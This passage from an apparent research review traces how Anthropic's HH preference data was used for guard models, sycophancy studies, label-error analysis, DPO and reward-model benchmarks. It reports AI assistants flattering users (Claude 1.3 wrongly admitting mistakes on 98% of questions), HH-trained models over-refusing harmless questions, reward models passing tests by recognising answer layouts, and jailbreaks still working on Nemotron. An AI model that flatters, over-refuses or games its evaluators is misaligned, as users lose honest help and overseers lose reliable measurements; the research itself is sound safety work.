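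Bianchi and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to measure harm. They trained a scoring model on the attackers' 0-to-4 ratings and took 100 test questions from the harmless half of HH. At first the model scored ordinary helpful answers as harmful because it had been trained only on red-team conversations. The safety results held up after they added 2,000 harmless examples to its training, and OpenAI's moderation tool broadly agreed. Anthropic's data contributed a varied list of things to refuse, but the good behaviour came from OpenAI's model, which wrote the answers.

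### Asking two questions about each answer

To build *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the Peking University group had Alpaca-7B answer each red-team question several times, and more than 70 crowdworkers labelled the answers. The crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. The HH data relies entirely on this kind of comparison, the less reliable of the two judgements.

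The safe-or-unsafe labels also made a different kind of training possible. Scores learned from pairs alone can't mark the point where an answer becomes acceptable. Ji and colleagues trained a separate *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and added a term to its loss that pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. They then trained the assistant to maximize

reward − λ × cost

where the reward model judges helpfulness alone. The weight λ adjusts itself during training. It rises while the assistant's answers are unsafe on average and falls once they are safe, which leaves the assistant free to pursue helpfulness.

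They compared this method with two simpler ones. In each case they started from Alpaca-7B and had GPT-4 judge how often the new model beat the original:

| Training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| HH data, one reward model | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| New data, one combined ranking | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| New data, separate rankings and a cost model | 85.6% | 82.6% |

The HH data made Alpaca somewhat safer and more helpful. New answers and new annotators added only two points of harmlessness when the annotators gave a single combined ranking. Nearly all the improvement came with the separate rankings and the training method built around them. Ji and colleagues also found that models trained on HH often declined to answer or gave too little detail, much like the audit's models. They were comparing their own dataset with a rival, using one small model and GPT-4 as the only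 judge, so the exact margins are less reliable than the overall pattern.

### Guard models

A guard model classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and the developer decides what to do with the result. Because the guard model doesn't generate replies to users, it can be trained on harmful conversations without learning to take part in them.

Meta's Llama Guard was among the first guard models built from a language model. For its data, Meta kept only the opening prompt of each of Anthropic's red-team conversations (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). One of Meta's models wrote new answers, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house red team labelled each prompt and each answer as safe or unsafe, with a category of harm. Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 examples and kept the rest for testing.

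The red team judged 7,228 of the prompts, just over half, to be safe. Attackers often began with harmless prompts, and some never moved on to dangerous ones. The crowdworkers' interests also shaped the mix of prompts given to the guard, which included 3,915 about planning crimes, 166 about guns and illegal weapons, and only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

Inan and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, and a perfect guard scores 1. On prompts from Meta's test set, where Meta's definitions of harm favoured its own guard, Llama Guard scored 0.945, OpenAI's moderation tool 0.764 and Google's Perspective 0.728. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's tool 0.856. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages that none of the three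 had trained on, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's tool 0.588. Meta thus trained a guard on about 10,000 examples, built on prompts that cost it nothing, that roughly matched a commercial tool, and gave the guard away.

In *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia built on both companies' work. It took prompts from the harmlessness half of the HH data, had a Mistral model answer them and paid 12 annotators to label the conversations. It then used 11,000 of these examples to train Llama Guard further. Llama Guard was therefore trained on attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers at two stages, first by Meta and then by Nvidia. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly dangerous prompts, the original Llama Guard recognized 87% and Nvidia's stricter version recognized all of them.

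Guard models can also be too cautious, flagging harmless text as unsafe. Nvidia's annotators could mark a borderline case as "needs caution". The stricter version of Nvidia's guard treated these cases as unsafe, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68 on OpenAI's test set, compared with 0.76 for plain Llama Guard. A permissive version that treated them as safe scored 0.77.

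Nvidia also ships the stricter guard as a filter with its Cosmos video models, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). If the guard flags a prompt, the user gets an error message instead of a video. In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), Nvidia says it used the Aegis prompts and guard to count unsafe answers from its own chat model. It also admits that known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, still worked on that model. IBM tested its guard on labelled answers from BeaverTails, according to *Granite Guardian* (2024).

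### The guard line in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Anthropic's HH data was one of several sources of prompts. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, combined it with three other collections, including jailbreaks that users had written for ChatGPT, to build Nvidia's second guard dataset. Current models refused too often to provide the harmful answers they needed, so they used an early Mistral model that complied with many of the requests. They generated another 5,200 responses, all refusals, with a newer Google model. The dataset has 34,248 samples. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on it beat Llama Guard 3, which Meta had built from the same model.

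Nvidia made the dataset in large part because of licensing. Ghosh and colleagues ruled out BeaverTails for commercial products because its answers came from Alpaca, which was trained on OpenAI's text. They ruled out WildGuardMix, another large dataset, because GPT-4 had generated 85% of its training portion. Anthropic's prompts had no such problem, and their MIT licence helped Nvidia build a dataset solely for safety.

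Researchers were still training guards on Aegis 2.0 in October 2026. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) compares three versions of one guard, each trained on a different dataset, with scores out of 100:

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
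| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on the test that came with its own training data, so guards, like reward models, work best on data similar to what they were trained on. The versions trained on Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix averaged 80.4 and 80.1, so by this date mostly synthetic data was about as useful for training a guard as data derived partly from the work of Anthropic's crowdworkers.

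Other guards have moved further from HH data. A table in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper, lists HH data plus in-house data as the training data for the first three generations of Llama Guard and for Google's ShieldGemma, but only in-house data for Llama Guard 4 (2025). The table is second-hand evidence and isn't exact. It counts all 13,997 of the first Llama Guard's examples as training data, including the quarter that Meta held back. For one of Nvidia's 2025 guards, it lists more than 500,000 examples, which *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes as synthetic. The training mixture in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) draws on more than 55 public datasets, and Aegis 2.0 makes up about 1% of it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) calls guard models a common safety layer and presents one whose makers started with a written constitution.

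Guards are the clearest case of Anthropic's data improving safety, since companies released and used them. Their makers measured how well the guards sort test prompts, but nobody in this line of work measured how much harm the guards prevented once people were using them.

### Developers who left the safety data out

A developer can download the HH data and use only the helpful half. In the audit, models trained this way refused at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts. The audit doesn't show that the helpful half made them less safe, because it didn't compare them with a model without that training. Anthropic's finding that helpful-only assistants were far easier to provoke suggests that it could.

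Among the known users of the HH data, no major developer clearly used the helpful half alone. The clearest case is Olmo-HH-Helpful, one user's experiment, though torchtune's built-in loader makes it easy for anyone to do the same. Poor disclosure is more common. MosaicML never specified which half it used, and Stability AI's model card for StableLM describes what went into the model but not what the model will refuse.

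Preference data with no safety content can also undo a model's existing safety. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, training on Chatbot Arena votes did this to Tülu 2, but training on HelpSteer, which also has no harm labels, did not. So the effect depends on which answers the judges preferred.

A developer can also make a model safer with other training data. Nvidia, for example, included unsafe prompts in the SFT data for Nemotron 3 Nano. Vicuna's developers used no safety dataset, but they trained the model on ChatGPT conversations, which included refusals. Ji and colleagues found Vicuna-7B about as safe as GPT-3.5-turbo on 140 red-team prompts, while Alpaca did much worse.

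Meta's and Nvidia's guard teams, Bianchi's group and the Peking University group made the opposite selection, using the attacks and leaving out harmless questions such as those about cooking.

### Can a release help if recipients choose what to use?

The released data helps developers who already want a safer model. Red-team prompts are expensive to collect, and Bianchi and colleagues needed only a few hundred of them, paired with new answers, to make a large difference. But if safety training is that cheap, cost probably wasn't what held back a developer who skipped it in 2023, and free data does little to persuade someone who sees refusals as a defect.

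Anthropic could hardly have forced developers to use both halves by mixing them together. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the halves share only one topic, general conversation between people and assistants, so a simple filter could separate questions about recipes from questions about robberies. Having software tools load both halves by default probably does more for the safety of casual projects than putting a warning on the dataset card.

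Guard models partly avoid the problem, since the company that runs a chatbot can add one even if the model's developer ignored safety. This protects the users of a hosted service, but it doesn't stop someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it, because that person can run the model without the guard.

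## The data as a shared test bed for research

Researchers can also advance safety by using a dataset to study how assistants go wrong, even if no chatbot improves immediately. Anthropic's release suited this purpose well because outsiders could read the human judgements, which OpenAI never published for InstructGPT.

### Do people reward flattery?

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

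The developers of all five assistants had used human feedback in training, so the researchers looked for a cause there. They took 15,000 random pairs from the helpful half of the HH data and had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted this model to the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

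Each φ is +1 if reply A shows more of a feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if neither does, and each α measures how much that feature counts. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it hadn't seen. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model reached about 72%, so a short list of readable features predicted the workers' choices almost as well.

Other things being equal, workers favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs. This was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Workers also favoured truthful replies.

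This study could have been done without the public release, since nearly all the researchers worked at Anthropic. For part of it, they used the reward model behind Claude 2, which outsiders couldn't access. The release mattered more for letting others check the result.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta point out that agreement is often appropriate, since a user who makes a correct claim should be told so. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and rate each reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (an explicit endorsement). In a check on 299 examples, the model matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

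They applied the grader to 18,060 examples from the HH data, to Chatbot Arena votes and to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The figures below show how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
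| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Anthropic's crowdworkers had a weak preference for agreement, much of it in cases where the user was right. Their preference shrank from 12.5 points when the stakes were low to 2.9 when they were high, whereas Arena voters' preference grew with the stakes. Still, the figure for contested moral claims shows that the HH data also favors agreement in some cases where the user isn't clearly right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model trained on many valid claims could still learn simply to agree with users.

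This considerably narrows the original explanation. Human feedback can contribute to sycophancy, but how much depends on who is asked and what they are asked about. The Meta team found a clearer effect outside the preference data. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. Comparing the datasets required public files, and using the HH data allowed researchers to re-examine the same source that Anthropic's researchers had used.

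### A quarter of the labels look wrong

Anthropic knew that its own researchers often disagreed with its crowdworkers, but it hadn't identified which labels in the published files were doubtful. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Fudan University, did so in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the HH training pairs, shuffling the pairs differently for each model. For each pair, they averaged the ten differences between the chosen and rejected replies' scores and called the result the preference strength.

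About 25% of the pairs had a negative strength, which means that the models score the rejected reply above the chosen one despite having trained on the opposite label. At the other extreme, a pair with a strength of 9.16 came from a request for a singer's home address. The chosen reply refused, and the rejected one supplied an address. Another pair, from a request for help with an outdoor running routine, had a strength of 0.003. Both replies only asked what kind of routine the user wanted, so the label provides almost no information about which is better.

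To check the method, the Fudan group had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. The group also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Reversing the labels in the two weakest tenths made those pairs useful.

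Some of these labels may reflect unusual tastes rather than mistakes, and GPT-4 may share the reward models' biases. But Anthropic's researchers had disagreed with about 37% of the labels they checked, so many of the suspect labels are plausibly wrong.

One remedy is *label smoothing*, which treats each label as probably, but not certainly, correct. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice, the loss becomes

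loss = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

With α = 0.1, this loss is lowest at p = 0.9, which corresponds to a score difference of log 9, or about 2.2. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so a mislabelled pair keeps pushing the scores in the wrong direction, whereas under the smoothed loss it stops once the difference reaches 2.2.

Wang and colleagues also used preference strength to set a larger margin for clearer pairs. They used the ten models' votes in place of the ratings that Meta's annotators had supplied for Llama 2.

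The method would work on other preference data, and the group also ran experiments on OpenAI's summarization comparisons. But finding the doubtful labels in the HH data required access to the files, and by 2024 many developers had trained on those labels. The group published a copy of the data with the strengths attached, so developers can now remove or reverse the worst pairs without first training ten reward models.

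### Small preferences that grow in training

In the HH data, the chosen reply averages 79.6 tokens and the rejected one 75.7, a difference of only 5%. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on these pairs with DPO. Training amplified the slight preference for longer replies, and the model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

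Their remedy is a penalty of α per token, which adds α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) to the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. If α = 0.01 and the chosen reply is 100 tokens longer, the penalty adds 1. At the start of training, when the rest of that quantity is zero, this lowers the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen reply is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which someone preferred the shorter answer. On HH prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, this improved win rates by close to 20% over ordinary DPO models that wrote answers of similar length.

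Researchers would have found the length problem without the HH data, because Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in OpenAI's summarization comparisons. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem without using HH in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They compared versions of Tülu 2 with and without DPO at three sizes and found that DPO produced better-liked answers, but that a popular benchmark exaggerated the gain because its judge, GPT-4, favoured longer answers.

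Other habits are harder to guess in advance. The blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examines an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on the HH data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a larger network's internal activity into simpler features, many of which a person can name. The post describes a search through 32,000 features in each of several layers for those that changed the model's score most.

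Many features looked sensible, such as those for staying on topic. But the reward model penalized web addresses so heavily that it scored a made-up link below an irrelevant fact about Paris. It also gave higher scores to replies that simply told users they were right and the assistant was wrong. Switching off the relevant features reduced these effects without removing them.

A reader searched the training data for web addresses. In 940 pairs only the rejected reply contained one, and in 199 only the chosen reply did. Crowdworkers may have had good reasons in each case, but a reward model can easily learn the shortcut of giving replies with links lower scores. Outsiders can study any reward model whose weights are public, but they also need the training data to trace its behaviour back to the human judgements behind it.

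The post covers one fairly old model and only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, so it is better as a demonstration than as a survey of reward models. Later research on the technique includes *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which used sparse autoencoders to look for safety-related features inside reward models.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied the same tool to the data itself. They converted both replies in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracted one list from the other and trained an autoencoder on the differences. This produced up to 32 readable features for each of seven datasets. They then measured how each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

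In the HH data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a reply's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from this never to admit doubt, and they cite earlier evidence that HH training makes models overconfident. Helping with a violent or illegal request also lowered a reply's chance by 14 points. Chatbot Arena voters had nearly the opposite preference. Refusing a request lowered a reply's chance by 31 points, and voters often penalized refusals of toxic requests, where refusing was right. That probably explains why training on Arena votes cut Tülu 2's safety score so sharply in Ivison and colleagues' experiments.

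The finding led Movva's group to a simple fix: they reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs that showed the dislike of refusals most strongly. This raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on Arena from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Studying public preference data thus produced a concrete safety gain, but the HH data served only as a comparison, and the group could have used another safety-minded dataset instead.

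### What 100 papers did with the data

Chehbouni and colleagues examined the 100 papers that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant among those citing Anthropic's paper by Bai and colleagues. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the HH data mainly as a benchmark for methods of optimizing a model on human preferences, or cited the paper as background.

The survey is the best available evidence of what researchers usually did with the data, and it suggests that they mostly worked on general training methods. But it doesn't measure the value of the research. A better optimization method can also help someone train a safer model, and a few good safety studies could matter more than dozens of benchmark results. Google Scholar's ranking also favours papers with many citations, so newer work was less likely to be included.

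The auditors also found that half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an alignment tax, as a consequence of making models safer. Bai and colleagues had described the trade-off as a possible limitation of their data, but later papers tended to treat it as inevitable with any data. Chehbouni and colleagues think that oversimplified goals and poor data cause part of the trade-off.

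The Peking University results support them, since Alpaca improved much more in both helpfulness and harmlessness when annotators judged the two separately. Some conflict will always remain, because refusing to explain how to hurt someone is unhelpful to the person asking. But refusing to discuss a harmless question about Muslims doesn't make a model any safer. By making the trade-off seem inevitable, the HH data may have made some researchers too willing to accept such failures.

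### DPO's debut

DPO is the most important method that researchers tested on the HH data. In the first of three experiments, Rafailov and colleagues had models continue film reviews, and a classifier labelled the more positive continuation as preferred. Because the classifier supplied the true reward, the researchers could measure exactly how well each method optimized it. DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same drift from the starting model, even when PPO was trained on the true reward.

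"Direct Preference Optimization" used OpenAI's summarization comparisons to test DPO against PPO. In GPT-4's evaluations, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges comparing the two methods' summaries preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

The third experiment, on dialogue, used the HH data. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the chosen replies, applied DPO and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with the chosen replies in the test set. Of the methods that needed little compute, only DPO beat those replies. It did about as well as a procedure that needs far more compute, in which the model writes 128 answers and a reward model picks the best.

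The test on the HH data was the least conclusive of the three comparisons between DPO and PPO. The researchers tried a PPO model that another developer had trained on this data, but couldn't get it to beat plain Pythia, so they used the best-of-128 procedure as a substitute for PPO. The chosen replies were also easy to beat, since early assistants had written them. GPT-4 judged only helpfulness, so the experiment didn't test whether DPO made a model safer, although the dataset also covered harmlessness.

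DPO still spread quickly. By March 2024, according to Park and colleagues, nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models had used it. Developers adopted it because it was simple and cheap to run. The method also works the same way whatever the preferences are, so it can be used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to comply with them, depending on which answers are labeled "chosen".

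Very little of this spillover should count as an effect of Anthropic's release, because very little of it depended on the HH data in particular. The derivation is algebra and needs no data, and the strongest evidence against PPO came from the film reviews and the summaries. The HH data showed that the method also worked on chatbot conversations, which was surely persuasive to people building chatbots. But by April 2023, StableVicuna's makers had already trained a reward model partly on Open Assistant's rankings and Stanford's Reddit votes, and either dataset could have provided a rougher test.

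Public preference data as a whole mattered more. Both sets of human judgements in the DPO paper came from safety researchers, one set from OpenAI and the other from Anthropic. If neither company had released anything, the Stanford group could still have published the method and the film-review result, but would have needed another source of human preferences. Forum votes were plentiful, though they compare posts written by people rather than by models. The paper would most likely have been slightly less convincing or come out a little later.

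### Still a test set in 2026

Researchers still test new methods on the HH data, partly because earlier papers did. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used it alongside UltraFeedback and OpenAI's summaries. They trained a very small model, with as few as 125 million parameters, on part of the human labels and had it label the remaining pairs. A larger model then learned from the new labels, with each pair weighted by the small model's confidence:

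weight = 2σ(difference in scores) − 1

A score difference of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. This method, using 20% of the human labels (about 34,000 pairs), beat ordinary DPO using all of them.

It is hard to tell how much of this result is due to the method and how much to the data. Wang and colleagues at Fudan had found that many of the human labels were wrong, which makes it easier for a tiny model to outdo them. The pairs labeled with high confidence may also be the ones where the better answer is clear. The judge was another reward model, which scored the trained model's answers against those of the version before preference training, so the experiment doesn't show that people would like the answers better.

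Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, presented a method that lets a user choose how much weight an assistant gives to each of several goals. For their "helpful assistant" task, they drew 8,000 training dialogues and 2,000 test dialogues from the HH data. They had Qwen3-8B write new replies and scored these with three open reward models, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, so the method did not learn from the crowdworkers' verdicts or the old assistants' replies. They took the data for a separate safety task from Peking University.

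A shared test set makes methods easier to compare, and the age of its replies matters little to someone who needs only prompts. Wrong labels are a bigger problem for anyone who uses the original verdicts as the answer key. If a reward model is right with probability a, and a fraction e of the test labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose the label error rate e is 0.25, roughly the share of training pairs on which the Fudan group's reward models disagreed with the label. A reward model that is right 80% of the time then scores 65%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 70%. The 10-point improvement is measured as 5 points, which a small study could easily miss. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a reward model that has learned to penalize web addresses or admissions of doubt can score higher for those faults.

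Reported progress on "harmlessness" is also hard to interpret, because the crowdworkers had no definition of harm to apply. A method can score better on this test by matching their choices more closely, including the many that favoured a confused reply.

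## Released reward models

A developer can also publish the reward model it trained on preference pairs, with or without the pairs. The pairs contain judgments of a fixed set of answers, but the reward model can score any number of new ones, using about as much compute for each as generating one token. Anyone who downloads the model can immediately use it to filter training data or run RLHF.

A reward model's flaws are harder to find and fix than a dataset's. Anyone who doubts a pair in the HH data can read both replies and delete the pair or reverse its label. A developer who has only the weights can test for a bias they already suspect, but can't look up where it came from. Readers could trace one open reward model's bias against replies with web addresses only because the training pairs were public. The usual fix is further training on new pairs, which borrowing the model was supposed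 to avoid.

A reward model also depends on one base model and its tokenizer. For reinforcement learning, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the assistant being trained, because mixing tokenizers is complicated. Preference pairs are plain text, so they work with any model.

### Who made the open reward models

| Maker | Reward model | Source of the judgements |
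|---|---|---|
| Safety group | Peking University's separate reward and cost models | Crowdworkers, who ranked helpfulness and harm separately |
| Community project | Open Assistant's DeBERTa model | Anthropic's and OpenAI's annotators, plus synthetic data |
| Company | Nvidia's HelpSteer line | Paid annotators |
| Company | Skywork-Reward | A selection of existing datasets, some labelled by people and some by language models |
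| Academic group | Starling | GPT-4 |

Peking University's cost model is unusual in that its scores have a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe answers. A developer could therefore use it as a rough guard model as well as in training.

Anthropic had kept its own reward models private, so Open Assistant's reward model was the closest thing to a ready-made one trained on safety laboratories' data.

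Nvidia's approach differs from the usual one. For Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *HelpSteer2*, about 1,000 annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, with at least three people rating each answer. The reward model learns to predict the ratings themselves, and a weighted sum turns them into one score. For the version built on Llama 3 70B, the sum is

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

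An answer rated 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 scores 6.45. If its verbosity rating were 4, it would score 5.65. A developer can see which quality lowered the score, but not why the network predicted that rating.

Anthropic's HH data also contributed slightly to HelpSteer2. About 29% of the samples are multi-turn conversations, and Nvidia didn't want to reuse ChatGPT's replies in them for licensing reasons, so it generated new ones with its own model, fine-tuned on conversations from Open Assistant and HH.

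### Borrowed judges on Meta's pairs

While developing Llama 2, Meta tested two open reward models and GPT-4 alongside its own reward models. These are the percentages of pairs on which each one picked the answer that annotators preferred:

| Test pairs | Model from the team behind Stanford's Reddit votes | Open Assistant | GPT-4 | Meta's helpfulness model | Meta's safety model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
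| Meta, helpfulness | 52.8 | 53.8 | 58.6 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Meta, safety | 43.8 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Anthropic, harmless | 34.2 | 68.4 | not tested | 71.0 | 74.7 |

Open Assistant's model scored close to chance on Meta's helpfulness pairs. It did much better on Anthropic's harmless pairs, at 68.4%, but its training mixture included HH data. On Meta's safety pairs it scored only 53.4%, so what it had learned about harm in training barely carried over to answers from Llama 2.

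The Reddit team's reward model did worse than chance at identifying the less harmful reply. On about two thirds of Anthropic's harmless pairs, it gave the higher score to the reply that crowdworkers considered more harmful. An assistant trained to maximize that score would probably have become less safe.

Meta's helpfulness model also scored low, at 63.2%, but many of the test pairs were close calls. It was right on 80.7% of the pairs where annotators had rated one answer "significantly better", and on 54.7% of the closest pairs. The outside models may also have done better on clear cases, but on the same full set of pairs they scored about nine points lower than Meta's on helpfulness.

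Part of Meta's advantage came from building its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, so that both would contain the same knowledge. If a reward model lacks information that the chat model has, it can't distinguish true claims from invented ones and may reward the inventions. A borrowed reward model usually comes from a different network, so such a mismatch is hard to avoid.

GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, beat both open reward models on Meta's preference pairs. So by mid-2023, a developer who wanted to use an existing model to judge responses might already have done better to prompt a general-purpose model than to use an open reward model.

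### RewardBench

Few developers can collect private test pairs as Meta did. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published a shared test with a public leaderboard, *RewardBench* (2024). Each of its 2,985 tasks has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher. The four task categories are Chat, Chat-Hard (telling good answers from great ones), Safety, and Reasoning.

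By October 2024 the leaderboard had more than 140 models, and the best, from Nvidia, scored 94.1%. High scores had become less informative by then, partly because some maths tasks showed the correct answer in a box and the wrong one after the words "# Answer", so a reward model could pass by recognizing the layout. Another reason was that GPT-4 had labeled which answer was better in some Chat-Hard tasks.

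*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compares Nvidia's reward model with one from Skywork and finds that GPT-4's labels probably affected their Chat-Hard scores. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the human-labelled subsets, but Skywork's led by 11 to 19 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included a set with GPT-4's judgements, so its model had probably learned GPT-4's preferences. This explanation comes from Nvidia, whose model lost to Skywork's in this category, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

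Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. Each of its 1,865 tasks has four answers, usually one right and three wrong, so guessing scores 25%. Most of the prompts come from real users' conversations and hadn't appeared in earlier tests. A new category, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any one correct answer.

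Here are some results from the June 2025 paper:

| Model | Average | Safety | Focus | Ties | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 79.5 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted as a judge | 76.5 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |
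| Allen Institute (Llama 3.1 70B) | 76.1 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 |

An open reward model small enough to run on one graphics card ranked first, ahead of the general-purpose models from Google and Anthropic. Safety was among its best categories. Its worst was judging whether an answer followed an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", even though a short program could check this perfectly.

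A year later, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) described experiments in which language models used written guidance to judge answers from RewardBench 2.

### How much safety researchers supplied

Malik and colleagues list 21 leading models, seven of them from Skywork. None of the downloadable models comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or the Peking University group. Anthropic's only entries are two Claude models, which outsiders can query but not download.

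Safety researchers could still have contributed through their data. Nvidia tested this when it trained Llama 3 70B separately on four datasets and scored the resulting reward models on the first RewardBench:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
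| HH | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer (the 2023 original) | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| None (Llama 3 70B Instruct) | 76.0 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |

Overall, the reward model trained on HH data did slightly worse than Meta's finished chat model, which had no reward training. On Safety, though, it scored 12 points higher than the chat model and 24 points higher than the reward model trained on the original HelpSteer. The HH data therefore helped specifically with judging harm, even in 2024 and with a much stronger base network.

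A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored even higher on Safety, although Nvidia had excluded unsafe content from the dataset. Wang and colleagues hadn't expected this. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs, roughly a sixteenth as many as Anthropic's crowdsourced HH data, yet the model trained on it judged refusals better. The comparison favours Nvidia a little, because it chose the weights of the five rated qualities to maximise its RewardBench score. For a larger model, using the helpfulness rating alone lowered the score by only one point, so tuning can't explain much of the gap.

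Safety researchers thus produced few of the leading open reward models, and by mid-2024 their best-known data was no longer the best available for training one. They contributed more to early models, such as Open Assistant's, and to the method of scoring reasoning step by step, described below.

### Chat models trained against a released judge

The best-documented case is Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which Nvidia released in October 2024 along with the reward model it had used and the data behind that. Annotators had compared pairs of answers and rated the strength of each preference, m, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Nvidia multiplied the usual loss by this number:

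loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In the blue sky example, the loss of 0.31 becomes 0.94 if the annotators found the chosen answer much better. Meta put its margin inside σ, which requires a minimum gap between the scores. Nvidia's version gives more weight to clear preferences without requiring a particular gap. The reward model trained with it scored 92.7 on RewardBench, against 91.5 with Meta's version.

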